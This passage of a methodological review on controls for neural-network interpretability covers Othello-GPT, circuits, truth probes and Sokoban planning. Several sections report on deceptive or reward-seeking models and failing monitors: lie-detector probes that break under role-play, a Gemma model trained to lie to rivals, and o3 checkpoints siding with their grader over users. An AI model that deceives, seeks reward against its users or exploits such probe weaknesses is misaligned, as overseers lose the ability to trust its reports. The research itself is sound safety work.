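The post gives chance as 0.50 and does not explain why the random network scored below it, at 0.36 to 0.39. The reason may be how the score was calculated. On a balanced yes-or-no task, a network that always gives the same answer has an accuracy of 0.50 but an F1 score, averaged over the two answers, of 0.333, which is exactly what the post reports for the randomised networks' performance on the task. If the post's IIA is also an F1 score, the random network scored slightly above what a constant answer would. Either way, the gap between the trained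 and the random network is large.

The author also randomised the trained BERT from the top down, as Adebayo and colleagues did with image classifiers. Randomising only the final classifier lowered task performance from 0.999 to 0.760, but IIA only from 0.952 to 0.947. When the last encoder layer was also random, performance fell to 0.333 and IIA to 0.682. The search can therefore make a damaged network follow the algorithm much better than it does on its own. IIA reached its floor once layers 7 and above were random.

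In a third test, the author shuffled the answers that the algorithm predicts, and IIA fell to 0.507. This rules out that a rotation can fit any set of answers. But shuffled answers follow no rule, so a plausible but wrong algorithm would be a stronger test, as the author says.

Searches with rotations can also fail on trained networks. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carry in four-digit addition. In two versions of a trained model, swaps produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% and 12.5% of new problems. The failure is informative because the method could have succeeded, but the model may still represent the carry in another layer or non-linearly.

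Linear maps also have a weakness. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that affects the output, into something that behaves like a variable. Suppose that g is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, and that n makes the next verb singular when negative and plural when positive. A linear map can use the coordinates g and n − 2g. For "the man", with g = −1 and n = −1, the second coordinate is 1. If we replace g with the value from "the woman" and keep the second coordinate, n becomes 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, and the verb becomes plural. Gender now appears to control the number of the verb, although the network never used gender to determine it.

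The team trained such maps on Pythia-1b and got the subject's gender to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The maps were rotations followed by a linear change to two coordinates. The team also proves that a linear map of this kind exists whenever the two directions separate the inputs and the outputs clearly enough. A similar theorem holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

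The same thing happened with the carry in addition, a more plausible variable than gender agreement in English verbs. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. Earlier work had failed to find the carry using rotations, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. When the team mapped how outputs changed across the two coordinates, one direction separated problems with a carry from those without, and moving along a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10. Removing both directions from the activations reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.1% on average. The model evidently doesn't need these directions much for addition, although other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a removal.

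The team calls such a variable a parasite feature. A related argument began in 2023, when Makelov and colleagues described swaps that work through normally inactive pathways. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a pathway does not automatically make an explanation wrong. That defence is weaker for the gender example, because the algorithm itself is false.

### How many circuits fit

Some researchers start with the network instead of an algorithm. They look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that does the task by itself, and then work out what each part computes. To test a circuit, they remove the rest of the network or replace its activations with those from another input.

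Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether such an explanation is unique, using networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly. Each circuit could be read as a combination of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations in total.

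The team got a similar result when it started from algorithms. It tried only two of the many formulas for XOR, and both matched the network with an IIA of 100%, in a total of 159 ways.

Some of these explanations differ only in unimportant ways. In another XOR network from the paper, two of the matching formulas differ mainly in whether a unit is interpreted as "both inputs are true" or as "not both", which is the same information with the sign reversed. A more substantial difference is which unit represents "at least one input is true". Two units in that network could each play this role, so even a researcher who knew the formula could not say which one did.

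Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Among the networks of different sizes for which the team found any explanation, fewer than 2% had exactly one match to an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading as a circuit.

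Méloux and colleagues briefly report that untrained networks that happen to compute a logic gate also have several valid explanations. Unlike the random language models above, these networks can do the task, so an explanation of how they do it may be true, but training cannot be the reason it fits.

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but different searches find different ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that an automatic method called ACDC found substantially different circuits when only the order in which it examined the attention heads within each layer changed. With another method, changing the names in the indirect-object texts also led to different circuits.

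### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Even if many circuits can do a task, a researcher can test whether a particular one does it better than a random part of the network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this comparison and several stricter requirements into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from transformers that other researchers had compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained models and covered induction, identifying indirect objects, choosing a later year and completing code documentation.

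The three strictest tests compare a circuit with an ideal one:

- Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to outperform each other about equally often.
- Independence requires that, once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality requires every connection to matter. To see how much an unnecessary connection matters, the team adds random paths to the circuit and measures the effect of removing connections from those.

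| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Code documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect objects | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits that failed every test came from GPT-2 small, while the other two trained circuits came from smaller models. The team could remove about half the connections in the later-year circuit, and about a fifth in the indirect-object circuit, without making either a worse match to the model.

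Failing the equivalence or independence test is more informative than passing it. A pass means only that the test found no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

A more lenient test compares the circuit with 100 random ones from the same model. The circuit passes if it matches the full model better than at least 96 of them do, which is enough to conclude, at a statistically significant level, that it would beat more than 90% of random circuits. The indirect-object and later-year circuits passed even when the random circuits were 90% as large as the whole model. The other two passed against random circuits 30% as large as the model. All four are therefore far from arbitrary, though none is ideal.

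Removing a circuit gave less consistent results. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing random connections from the rest of the model. But when the team replaced activations with those from a similar text, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the indirect-object or later-year circuit alone. This did not happen when they set activations to zero. So a circuit's apparent importance can depend on what researchers replace its activations with.

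The number of random circuits also matters, because a comparison with only one can be badly misleading. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares a circuit of six attention heads in a particle-physics model with 200 random sets of six. The circuit scored 0.953 and the random sets averaged 0.869, but eight of them scored at least as high as the circuit. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), removing one random set of heads from Pythia 1B raised the measured score from 4% to 36%, while removing each of eight other random sets gave an average of 8%.

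All these random circuits come from the trained network, so a circuit that outperforms them is unusual within that network but was not necessarily created by training. An untrained network that computes a logic gate by chance also has some parts that matter more than others. To show that training created the circuit, researchers would have to repeat both the search and the test on untrained copies of the network.

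### What an intervention adds to a probe

Interventions can distinguish between explanations that fit all the same observations. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) demonstrates this with a network that reads three handwritten digits, reduces each to one bit and computes its answer from the three bits. The observer sees only images in which large digits are red and small ones are green, and several causal models fit everything the observer sees. For each of these models, there is a network that fits the same observations but on which the model mispredicts at least 36% of interventions. Swapping the bits between inputs can eliminate the wrong models. The remaining models predict every such swap correctly, provided the true model was among the original 64 candidates.

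In a language model, researchers can rarely list every candidate algorithm. They usually test a few they have thought of, and a high IIA for one does not rule out those they did not test. They also have to learn the alignment map, whereas the digit-reading network had one known bit for each digit. A learned map can perform the computation itself, as a probe can, but the map can also steer the network's output.

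An intermediate IIA, such as 80%, could mean that a network follows the algorithm loosely on all inputs, or exactly on some and not at all on others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) distinguishes these cases by testing swaps between individual inputs in both directions and grouping the inputs for which the swaps succeed. The algorithm correctly predicts the results of swaps within such a group, while the network may be doing something else on the remaining inputs.

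## Case studies of knowledge, plans and goals

Some of the best-known claims about trained networks are that they track a game board they never see, represent whether a statement is true, plan ahead, seek reward or detect changes in their own activations. The evidence comes from the kinds of probes and interventions described in earlier sections, and some of it rules out other explanations much better than the rest.

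### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc flips every opposing disc it encloses in a straight line, so a disc can change colour many times during a game. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. It received no picture of the board and no rules, but they claimed that it keeps track of the board.

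Their evidence came from non-linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports an error rate of 26.2% on a randomly initialised network and 1.7% on the trained one. Training made a large difference, but the probes still classified about three squares in four correctly on the untrained network, so a score of 74% on a trained network would have been very little evidence of learning.

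Linear probes did much worse on the trained network, and Li and colleagues concluded that it represents the board non-linearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gives a simpler explanation. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves in turn, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if neither is true. Only a non-linear probe can detect such a match between two variables.

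Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty", and accuracy reached 99.6%, compared with 75.0% for black, white or empty. Their linear probe on a random network reached only 37%, well below the 61.8% achieved by always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game. The probe on the random network may therefore have trained poorly, in which case the 37% exaggerates the effect of training the network.

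Garg provides a more demanding baseline that uses a record of which player placed each disc but ignores flips. It classifies 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty. The linear probe for these colours scored 74% in the same analysis, so it provides no evidence that the network tracks flips. For "mine", "yours" and "empty", the baseline scored 81% and the linear probe scored 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

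Nanda and colleagues also used the probe's directions to edit the model's representation of the board. To turn an opponent's disc into one belonging to the player about to move, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. They compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 test positions, the average number of errors was 2.72 without the edit and 0.10 with it. Erasing a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

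This is stronger evidence than a match found by searching for an alignment map, because the probe learned its directions from board labels and not from the model's predictions. Nanda and colleagues compared the edits with leaving the activations alone. Random vectors of the same length would have been a useful further control, though adding one is very unlikely to make the model predict the legal moves of a particular altered board.

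The model doesn't always seem to need the whole board to find the legal moves. If it worked out the board first, the complete board should be readable at an earlier layer than the moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Edits to late positions still worked, with 0.11 errors on average, so the model also uses the board late in the game.

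Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that a linear map could closely match one model's final activations to another's. They consider this much stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier studies provided. But networks that receive the same moves can resemble one another without training, so the comparison needs untrained copies. The flips and the edits are better evidence, and they make Othello-GPT one of the best-supported cases of a learned representation.

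### Truth and wording

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent the truth of a statement along a linear direction. Garg tested how well a classifier could tell true statements from false ones using only short sequences of characters and words. The classifier did little better than guessing on most of the datasets, but it reached 97% to 99% accuracy on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. A statement that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is probably true whatever number follows, so a probe trained and tested on such statements shows almost nothing about the model.

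Testing on a different topic removes these clues. When Garg trained the classifier on the two number datasets and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it was 49% accurate, while the published probes reached 97%. When the training data were city locations and the test data were negated translations, the classifier scored 50% and the probes scored 96% to 99%. The models have therefore learned something that separates true statements from false ones and carries over between topics.

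True statements are usually also more probable than false ones. Developers train chatbots to give true answers, so a true answer usually also follows the instructions. A probe trained on ordinary examples to tell true statements from false ones could therefore be tracking truth, probability or compliance with instructions.

### Lie detectors and role-play

Researchers have proposed using similar probes to detect when a chatbot lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes from earlier studies on models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, pairing each character's false answer with the ordinary assistant's true answer to the same question.

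Most of the probes seemed to work on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. But every false answer followed a role-play prompt and every true one an ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The team therefore also placed true and false answers after the same role-play prompt.

The team added three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more probable. In the belief test, the model plays a character who privately believes something false. In the compliance test, for example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for four of the earlier probes and the team's own.

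| What the probe learned from | Role-play, different prompts | Role-play, same prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
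| Statements plus questions that require a wrong answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the compliance test, apparently because they classify following an instruction as honest. The exception, based on the question "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.96 on that test but 0.00 on the belief test.

Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the new probe's perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because they chose its training data to separate truth from likelihood and compliance. Its role-play scores, which stayed at 0.90 or above on all three models, are more informative. But other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the likelihood, belief and compliance tests, but scored only 0.17 on role-play answers that followed the same prompt.

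These results also depend on what counts as a lie. The team calls an answer a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says, even if it suits the character the model is playing. Someone who thinks an actor in a play isn't lying could consider a probe correct when it follows the character's beliefs. The team chose its definition for safety reasons, because a false answer can mislead a user whether or not the model is playing a role.

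### When truth and the required answer coincide

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that how researchers train a truth probe can make it score far below chance on a model that lies, so a low score alone doesn't show that the model has learned to hide the truth. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and give a rival the opposite value.

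Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the secret bit and the required answer are always identical. It is then impossible to tell from the training data which of the two the probe tracks. In conversations with rivals, the two are opposites. Reversing the labels turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so a probe that perfectly tracks the required answer scores 0 as a truth detector in these conversations, even if the model still represents the truth.

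Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards to play the game until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on activations from play with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on activations from play with rivals. A probe trained on both reached 1.000 on the same rival activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, some of them from rivals, so the improvement doesn't come only from separating the two labels. But it does show that the truth could still be read from the activations despite the first probe's low score.

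It doesn't show that the model computes or uses the truth. The prompt includes the bit, and the second probe may just read a copy of it, which even an untrained network can preserve. In a harder version where the model had to infer the bit, none of the tested models reliably deceived rivals.

Training a new probe for every condition can also be misleading. Jayabahu gave the same Llama model 14 different versions of its instructions. With rivals, probes trained separately for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe reused for all of them had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. On one version, both probes scored perfectly with allies, but with rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the reused one scored 0.986. Most of the apparent differences between instructions therefore came from retraining the probe.

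Even if a probe tracks truth, the features it weights most heavily may have little influence on the model's answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to examine a published truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked latents by how closely their directions matched the probe's, then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each latent. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 latents that ranked high in both changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for similarity to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

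Part of this difference arises because the team chose the first group partly for its effect on the answer. A second comparison avoids this problem because the team selected latents by their contribution to the probe's score, including how active they were, without looking at the model's answers. Removing 16 of these latents changed 17.6% of answers, while removing the 16 whose directions best matched the probe changed 6.1%. A probe's weights alone are therefore a poor way to identify what the model uses.

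Removing the latents that ranked high in both lists did not make the model more honest either. Among 800 statements, the removal changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy did not improve. Language models appear to have learned a distinction related to truth, but whether any existing probe detects lies in general is much less certain.

### Plans in Sokoban

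In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a small maze onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game through reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to rewards. Nobody gave it a separate model of the game for simulating future moves. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for each square of the board and updates them three times before every move. Bush and colleagues claim that the network plans, by which they mean that it forms plans, evaluates their consequences and acts on them.

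Linear probes were trained to predict either the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square or the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. The five possible answers are the four directions and "never". The probes were scored by macro F1, which weights the five answers equally, so a probe can't do well by always choosing "never". For the agent's own movements, a probe that read one square of the third layer scored 0.85, while one that read a single square of the raw board scored 0.23. With a patch of 3 × 3 squares, the scores were 0.90 and 0.46.

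The raw board is a weak baseline, though, because each square shows only what is on it, while the network's activations for that square have received information from other squares over several rounds of processing. A network with random weights would spread information between squares too. An untrained agent would show how much this contributes, but the main experiments did not include one.

An untrained agent would play differently, so its own games would give the probes different labels. A better control would be to feed the untrained agent games played by the trained agent and train probes to predict the trained agent's future moves.

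Bush and colleagues compared checkpoints, copies of the network saved during training. They saved one after every million moves for the first 50 million of 250 million moves. At checkpoints where the probes scored higher, the agent also gained more from extra time to process the board before moving. We would expect this if the agent used these variables to plan, but many abilities improve early in training and would therefore correlate with each other. The team also trained new probes on each checkpoint's own games, so the scores reflect changes in the agent's play as well as in its activations.

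The interventions are better evidence. The team designed levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route, along with a direction that pointed the agent onto the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when the team added random directions of similar size instead.

| Layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
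|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often on the agent's route. At the third layer, their success rate had a standard deviation of 38 points across five attempts, so some must have worked much better than others. Perhaps many kinds of disturbance on the short route can make the agent leave it. These random directions were all added to the trained agent, so they are no substitute for a test on an untrained one.

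In another set of 200 levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor. The agent solved none of these without extra processing time, but adding suitable probe directions let it solve levels it otherwise failed. These successes are harder to explain as the effect of a mere disturbance, because the agent still had to complete the puzzle.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar agent on standard difficult levels. Changing the predicted direction of a box changed the agent's actions accordingly in 49% of cases, or 83% when they counted a success with any of the three other directions. Changing the agent's own predicted direction worked only 7% of the time. The agent therefore seems to rely mainly on its plan for the boxes. Bush and colleagues' high success rates for the agent's route may be partly due to their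 simpler levels, where they edited many squares and repeated the edits at every step.

The two studies disagree about how the agent forms a plan. Bush and colleagues describe a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and abandons routes that turn out to be bad. Much of their evidence is plans decoded from hand-made levels. They also found that the agent needed more processing time for longer corridors. The architecture might explain some of this, since each filter covers only 3 × 3 squares, so information about a distant box takes time to arrive.

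Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the agent compares the value of different plans, and the benefit of extra time did not depend on how many positions the standard search algorithm A* had to examine. They conclude, with low confidence, that the agent does not search explicitly. Both studies support the claim that the agent represents a plan and acts on it. But Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also requires the agent to evaluate its plans, and the evidence for that is weaker.

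### Reading a network's task from its weights

Takehi and colleagues (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell what a small network had learned to do just by reading its weights as text. They reported no controls. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using new networks, more attempts and grading rules written in advance. He also included ten untrained networks, and Claude identified all ten as untrained.

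Untrained networks are fairly easy to recognise because their weights often stay within limits set by the software and their biases may be exactly zero. Claude's explanations cited such clues, so its ability to recognise untrained networks doesn't show that it can tell what a trained network was trained to do.

One of Kundu's mistakes shows how a network's shape can be confused with what it learned. He trained four networks on simple control tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, and gave them all 8 inputs and 4 outputs so that their shape would not reveal the task. But LunarLander, the spacecraft task, normally has this shape. Claude answered "LunarLander" in all 7 runs on the LunarLander network, but also in 19 of 21 runs on the other three. If Kundu had tested only the LunarLander network and untrained ones, the result would have looked perfect.

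Testing a claim about a network's goal therefore requires networks trained on different goals. The answer "LunarLander" is evidence only if it is more common for a network trained on LunarLander than for one trained on something else. Here it was only about 1.1 times as common. The same problem occurred with three networks, one trained on Python, one on English and one on Japanese written in Latin letters. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, so it was always right about the English network, but its answers gave no information about which text a network was trained on.

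Claude did much better with networks that played Atari games. Without a list of candidates, it named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts, including all 5 for Pong, and never named Pong for the other three networks. It found which locations in the console's memory had the largest weights, and often used a memory map it remembered to identify what they stored, such as the position of the ball. It failed all 5 times on Ms. Pac-Man, for which it had no map that fitted.

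Naming the game doesn't identify the network's goal, because a network trained to lose at Pong would presumably also depend on the positions of the ball and the paddle. To test whether Claude can identify the goal, Kundu would have to train networks on the same game with opposite rewards.

His experiment on flattery comes closer. He fine-tuned three pairs of small language models so that one model in each pair was honest and the other sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with the user. Given only the weights, Claude picked the sycophantic model in all six runs. Guessing would get all six right one time in 64 if the runs were independent, but two runs on the same pair could succeed because of the same clue. The result is promising, though Claude only had to choose between two known possibilities, not discover an unknown goal.

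### Reward-seeking during training

Different goals often lead a large language model to behave in the same way. During reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers, and an answer that scores well usually also helps the user. Good answers alone therefore cannot show whether the model is trying to satisfy the grader or help the user.

Højmark and colleagues (July 2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sides with its grader or with its users or developers. They took versions from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training and taught each version that its grader wanted something different from what its users or developers wanted. Later versions sided more with the grader.

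All the versions came from the same run, so their shared architecture and starting point can't explain the change. The conflict between the grader and the users makes the test much more specific than an ordinary measure of performance. But later versions may simply be better at acting on what researchers teach them about the grader. Training a second copy for just as long with a reward for siding with the users would help separate a learned goal from this general improvement. The behaviour also doesn't show how the network represents the goal, or whether it represents one.

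### Introspection

Some researchers claim that language models can observe and report their own internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of this claim must meet two conditions. The model must not be able to succeed using clues in the input, and its report must come from a process that represents its own internal states. Using those states isn't enough, because a model does that in every task.

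The first experiment re-examined, by Ji-An and colleagues in 2025, used short descriptions of everyday actions, some of them unethical. They trained a probe on a model's activations to detect the unethical ones, then divided the descriptions into two groups by their position along the probe's direction. The model saw examples labelled with their group and had to predict the group of new ones. It did well, and seemed to do so by reading its own activations. But the groups largely matched the ethical distinction, so the model could also have succeeded by judging whether each action was ethical.

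Singh and colleagues removed this connection by shuffling the ethical labels before training the probe. The resulting direction still divided the model's activations into two groups, but these had no obvious meaning. The model's accuracy dropped almost to the level of always choosing the larger group. Another version of the original experiment defined the groups by the direction along which the activations varied most. A probe that saw only the input embeddings predicted these groups about as well as the model did.

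The first result doesn't prove that models cannot introspect. A direction fitted to random labels may be unusually hard to learn from a few examples, and a model might still have access to more meaningful parts of its activations. The first condition is also hard to apply. Any label based on a model's activations can in principle be predicted from its input, so it is more useful to test whether simple clues are enough to predict the label, which depends on how much computation counts as simple.

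A second study, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, asked models to predict the relative strength of a known fact and a contradictory claim in the prompt. For example, a model might weigh Paris against Rome as the capital of France. The labels had three levels, and the models' accuracy ranged from 42% to 54%. Singh and colleagues trained a probe on the input embeddings of just two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the sentence that contained the contradiction. The probe scored between 50% and 57%.

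Changing the activations directly makes for a stronger test, because the input alone can't reveal the change. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a vector for a concept to the activations of Claude models. The models sometimes reported the change, and they rarely reported one when nothing had been added. But they only had to distinguish altered activations from normal ones, so they could have succeeded by detecting that something was unusual.

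Singh and colleagues therefore added a condition in which only the prompt was unusual. They told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not directly change its activations. Lindsey's result held in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, but both models also often classified the strange prompts as changes to their activations. When they could choose between a changed prompt, changed activations and no change, they still could not reliably tell the two kinds of change apart. An untouched model is too weak a control for this claim, much as an untrained network was too weak a control for reading goals.

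Success in the three-way test would not show that a network monitors its own states either. The network could follow a simple rule of reporting altered activations whenever an activation vector became unusually long, without representing its own states in any richer sense. Singh and colleagues think researchers would also have to find a separate mechanism for self-monitoring inside the network. They could not repeat the test on the Claude model that Lindsey studied, so it is unclear whether its reports have the same explanation.

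## Matching the control to the claim

A control helps test a claim only if it removes what the claim is about and leaves everything else as intact as possible. To show that a network learned a property, a researcher has to remove the learning. To show that the network uses the property, the researcher has to keep the learning and change the property while the network runs.

### What each comparison holds fixed

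| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Step-0 weights | Everything training did | Architecture and the network's own random starting values |
| Re-randomised weights | The arrangement of the weights | Architecture, and the mean and variance of each weight matrix |
| Random weights with trained embeddings | Everything learned after the embedding table | Architecture and the learned vector for each token |
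| One layer reset | That layer's learned weights | All the other layers |
| Random rotation of the activations | How the activations line up with neurons or with another network | All lengths, distances and angles |
| Early checkpoint | The later part of training | Architecture, starting values and training so far |
| Training on shuffled data | The relation between inputs and labels | Architecture, inputs and training procedure |
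| Changed architecture | One design choice | Data, objective and training procedure |

Researchers often choose between these controls based on which are practical. Anyone can re-randomise an open model, but step-0 weights exist only if the developer saved them, as Pythia's developers did. Rotating activations or resetting a layer requires no training, but shuffling the data or changing the architecture means training a new network, which few researchers can afford at the size of a large language model.

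An early checkpoint may already contain whatever the network learns fastest, so it is better for finding when a change happened than for ruling out learning. Training on shuffled labels also changes a network's weights, and the network may learn features of the inputs while memorising the labels. *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (2024) therefore uses such a network alongside one with random weights. If a finding is absent from the random network but present after training on shuffled labels, it depends on training but not on the true relation between inputs and labels.

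For a claim about fine-tuning, the natural null is the same fine-tuning repeated with another seed. Chen and colleagues warn against using runs from a different training method as the null. For one public model, they had a single checkpoint from a stage of preference training, and their only measure of run-to-run variation came from reinforcement-learning runs. They report the size of the change at that stage but do not claim that it exceeds ordinary variation.

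### Resetting part of a network

Resetting a layer to its starting weights can have a very different effect from giving it new random ones. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tried both on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Putting new random weights in any single layer reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Resetting a single layer to its starting weights did serious damage only when it was the first layer.

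The rest of the network had evidently adapted to those random values. Training may therefore add nothing essential to a layer that the trained network needs. If a structure matches one in the step-0 network, that is evidence against the claim that training produced it, but not against the claim that the network uses it.

Resetting one layer at a time can also make layers look less important than they are. In ResNets, many layers tolerated even new random weights, probably because connections that skip a layer carry most of the signal past it. But when Zhang and colleagues reset all the tolerant layers of a 152-layer network together, performance dropped badly.

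Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a related problem with the layer-by-layer test that Adebayo and colleagues applied to saliency maps. They randomised only the upper layers of an image classifier. The maps still marked many of the same places, such as faces and the outline of a fish, and still left out the lake and the grass. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, it cannot affect the output whatever the upper layers do. An accurate map should therefore leave the patch blank both before and after randomisation, but the test counts this similarity against the map.

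### Rotations and stricter nulls

A random rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so it cannot change a similarity score such as CKA. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses random rotations to test claims that a particular linear map translates one model's activations into another's. The ordinary test accepted a map if either its R² or the CKA between the two sets of activations was above 0.5. A random rotation lowered R² to about −0.96, much worse than always predicting the average, but did not change CKA, because the CKA formula does not include the map.

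Of 20 deliberately wrong maps between Pythia models, 12 passed the ordinary test. An intervention test worked better, in which the researchers altered an activation in one model, used the map to carry the change over to the other, and compared the effects on the two outputs. All the wrong maps failed this test, and all four correct ones passed.

Rotating the activations is no use for testing a claim that a property is linearly decodable, because an ordinary linear probe can learn to undo the rotation. It is more useful for testing claims about individual neurons, because it spreads each neuron's activity over many others.

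A null's strictness also depends on the measurement. Shuffled labels are a weak control for a probe's accuracy on new examples, because no probe can predict random labels. But a direction fitted to shuffled labels can still change a network's output. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compares these directions with random directions that have the same covariance as the network's activations. If the random directions work as well as the proposed one, any typical disturbance may be enough to change the output. If the directions fitted to shuffled labels work as well, the fitting procedure can produce the effect by itself. The paper describes the shuffled-label control as stricter and reports that it was the one that discriminated.

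*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) applies several nulls of increasing strictness to models of gene activity. The weakest shuffles each entry of the gene vectors across genes, which destroys all geometry. A much stricter null shuffles the labels for which genes regulate each other, but only among pairs of genes with similar joint activity and similar numbers of links. A result that exceeds this null cannot come from joint activity alone. In the strictest test, a result must exceed the highest threshold set by any of the nulls.

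### The Monte Carlo test

After choosing a comparison, a researcher has to decide how many random networks to use. Suppose they run the same analysis on a trained network and on B random ones. If training makes no difference to the score, the trained network's score is one more draw from the same distribution, and each of the B + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest. The p-value introduced earlier for probes is therefore p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1), where the 1 in the numerator counts the trained network. With B = 20 and no random network scoring as high, p = 1/21, or about 0.048. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the test is valid for any B, and that B only limits how small the p-value can get.

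Testing many layers requires more random networks. For 12 layers, the simplest correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks to reach. Twenty are enough when comparing the trained network's best layer with each random network's best layer, but this comparison only shows that some layer stands out.

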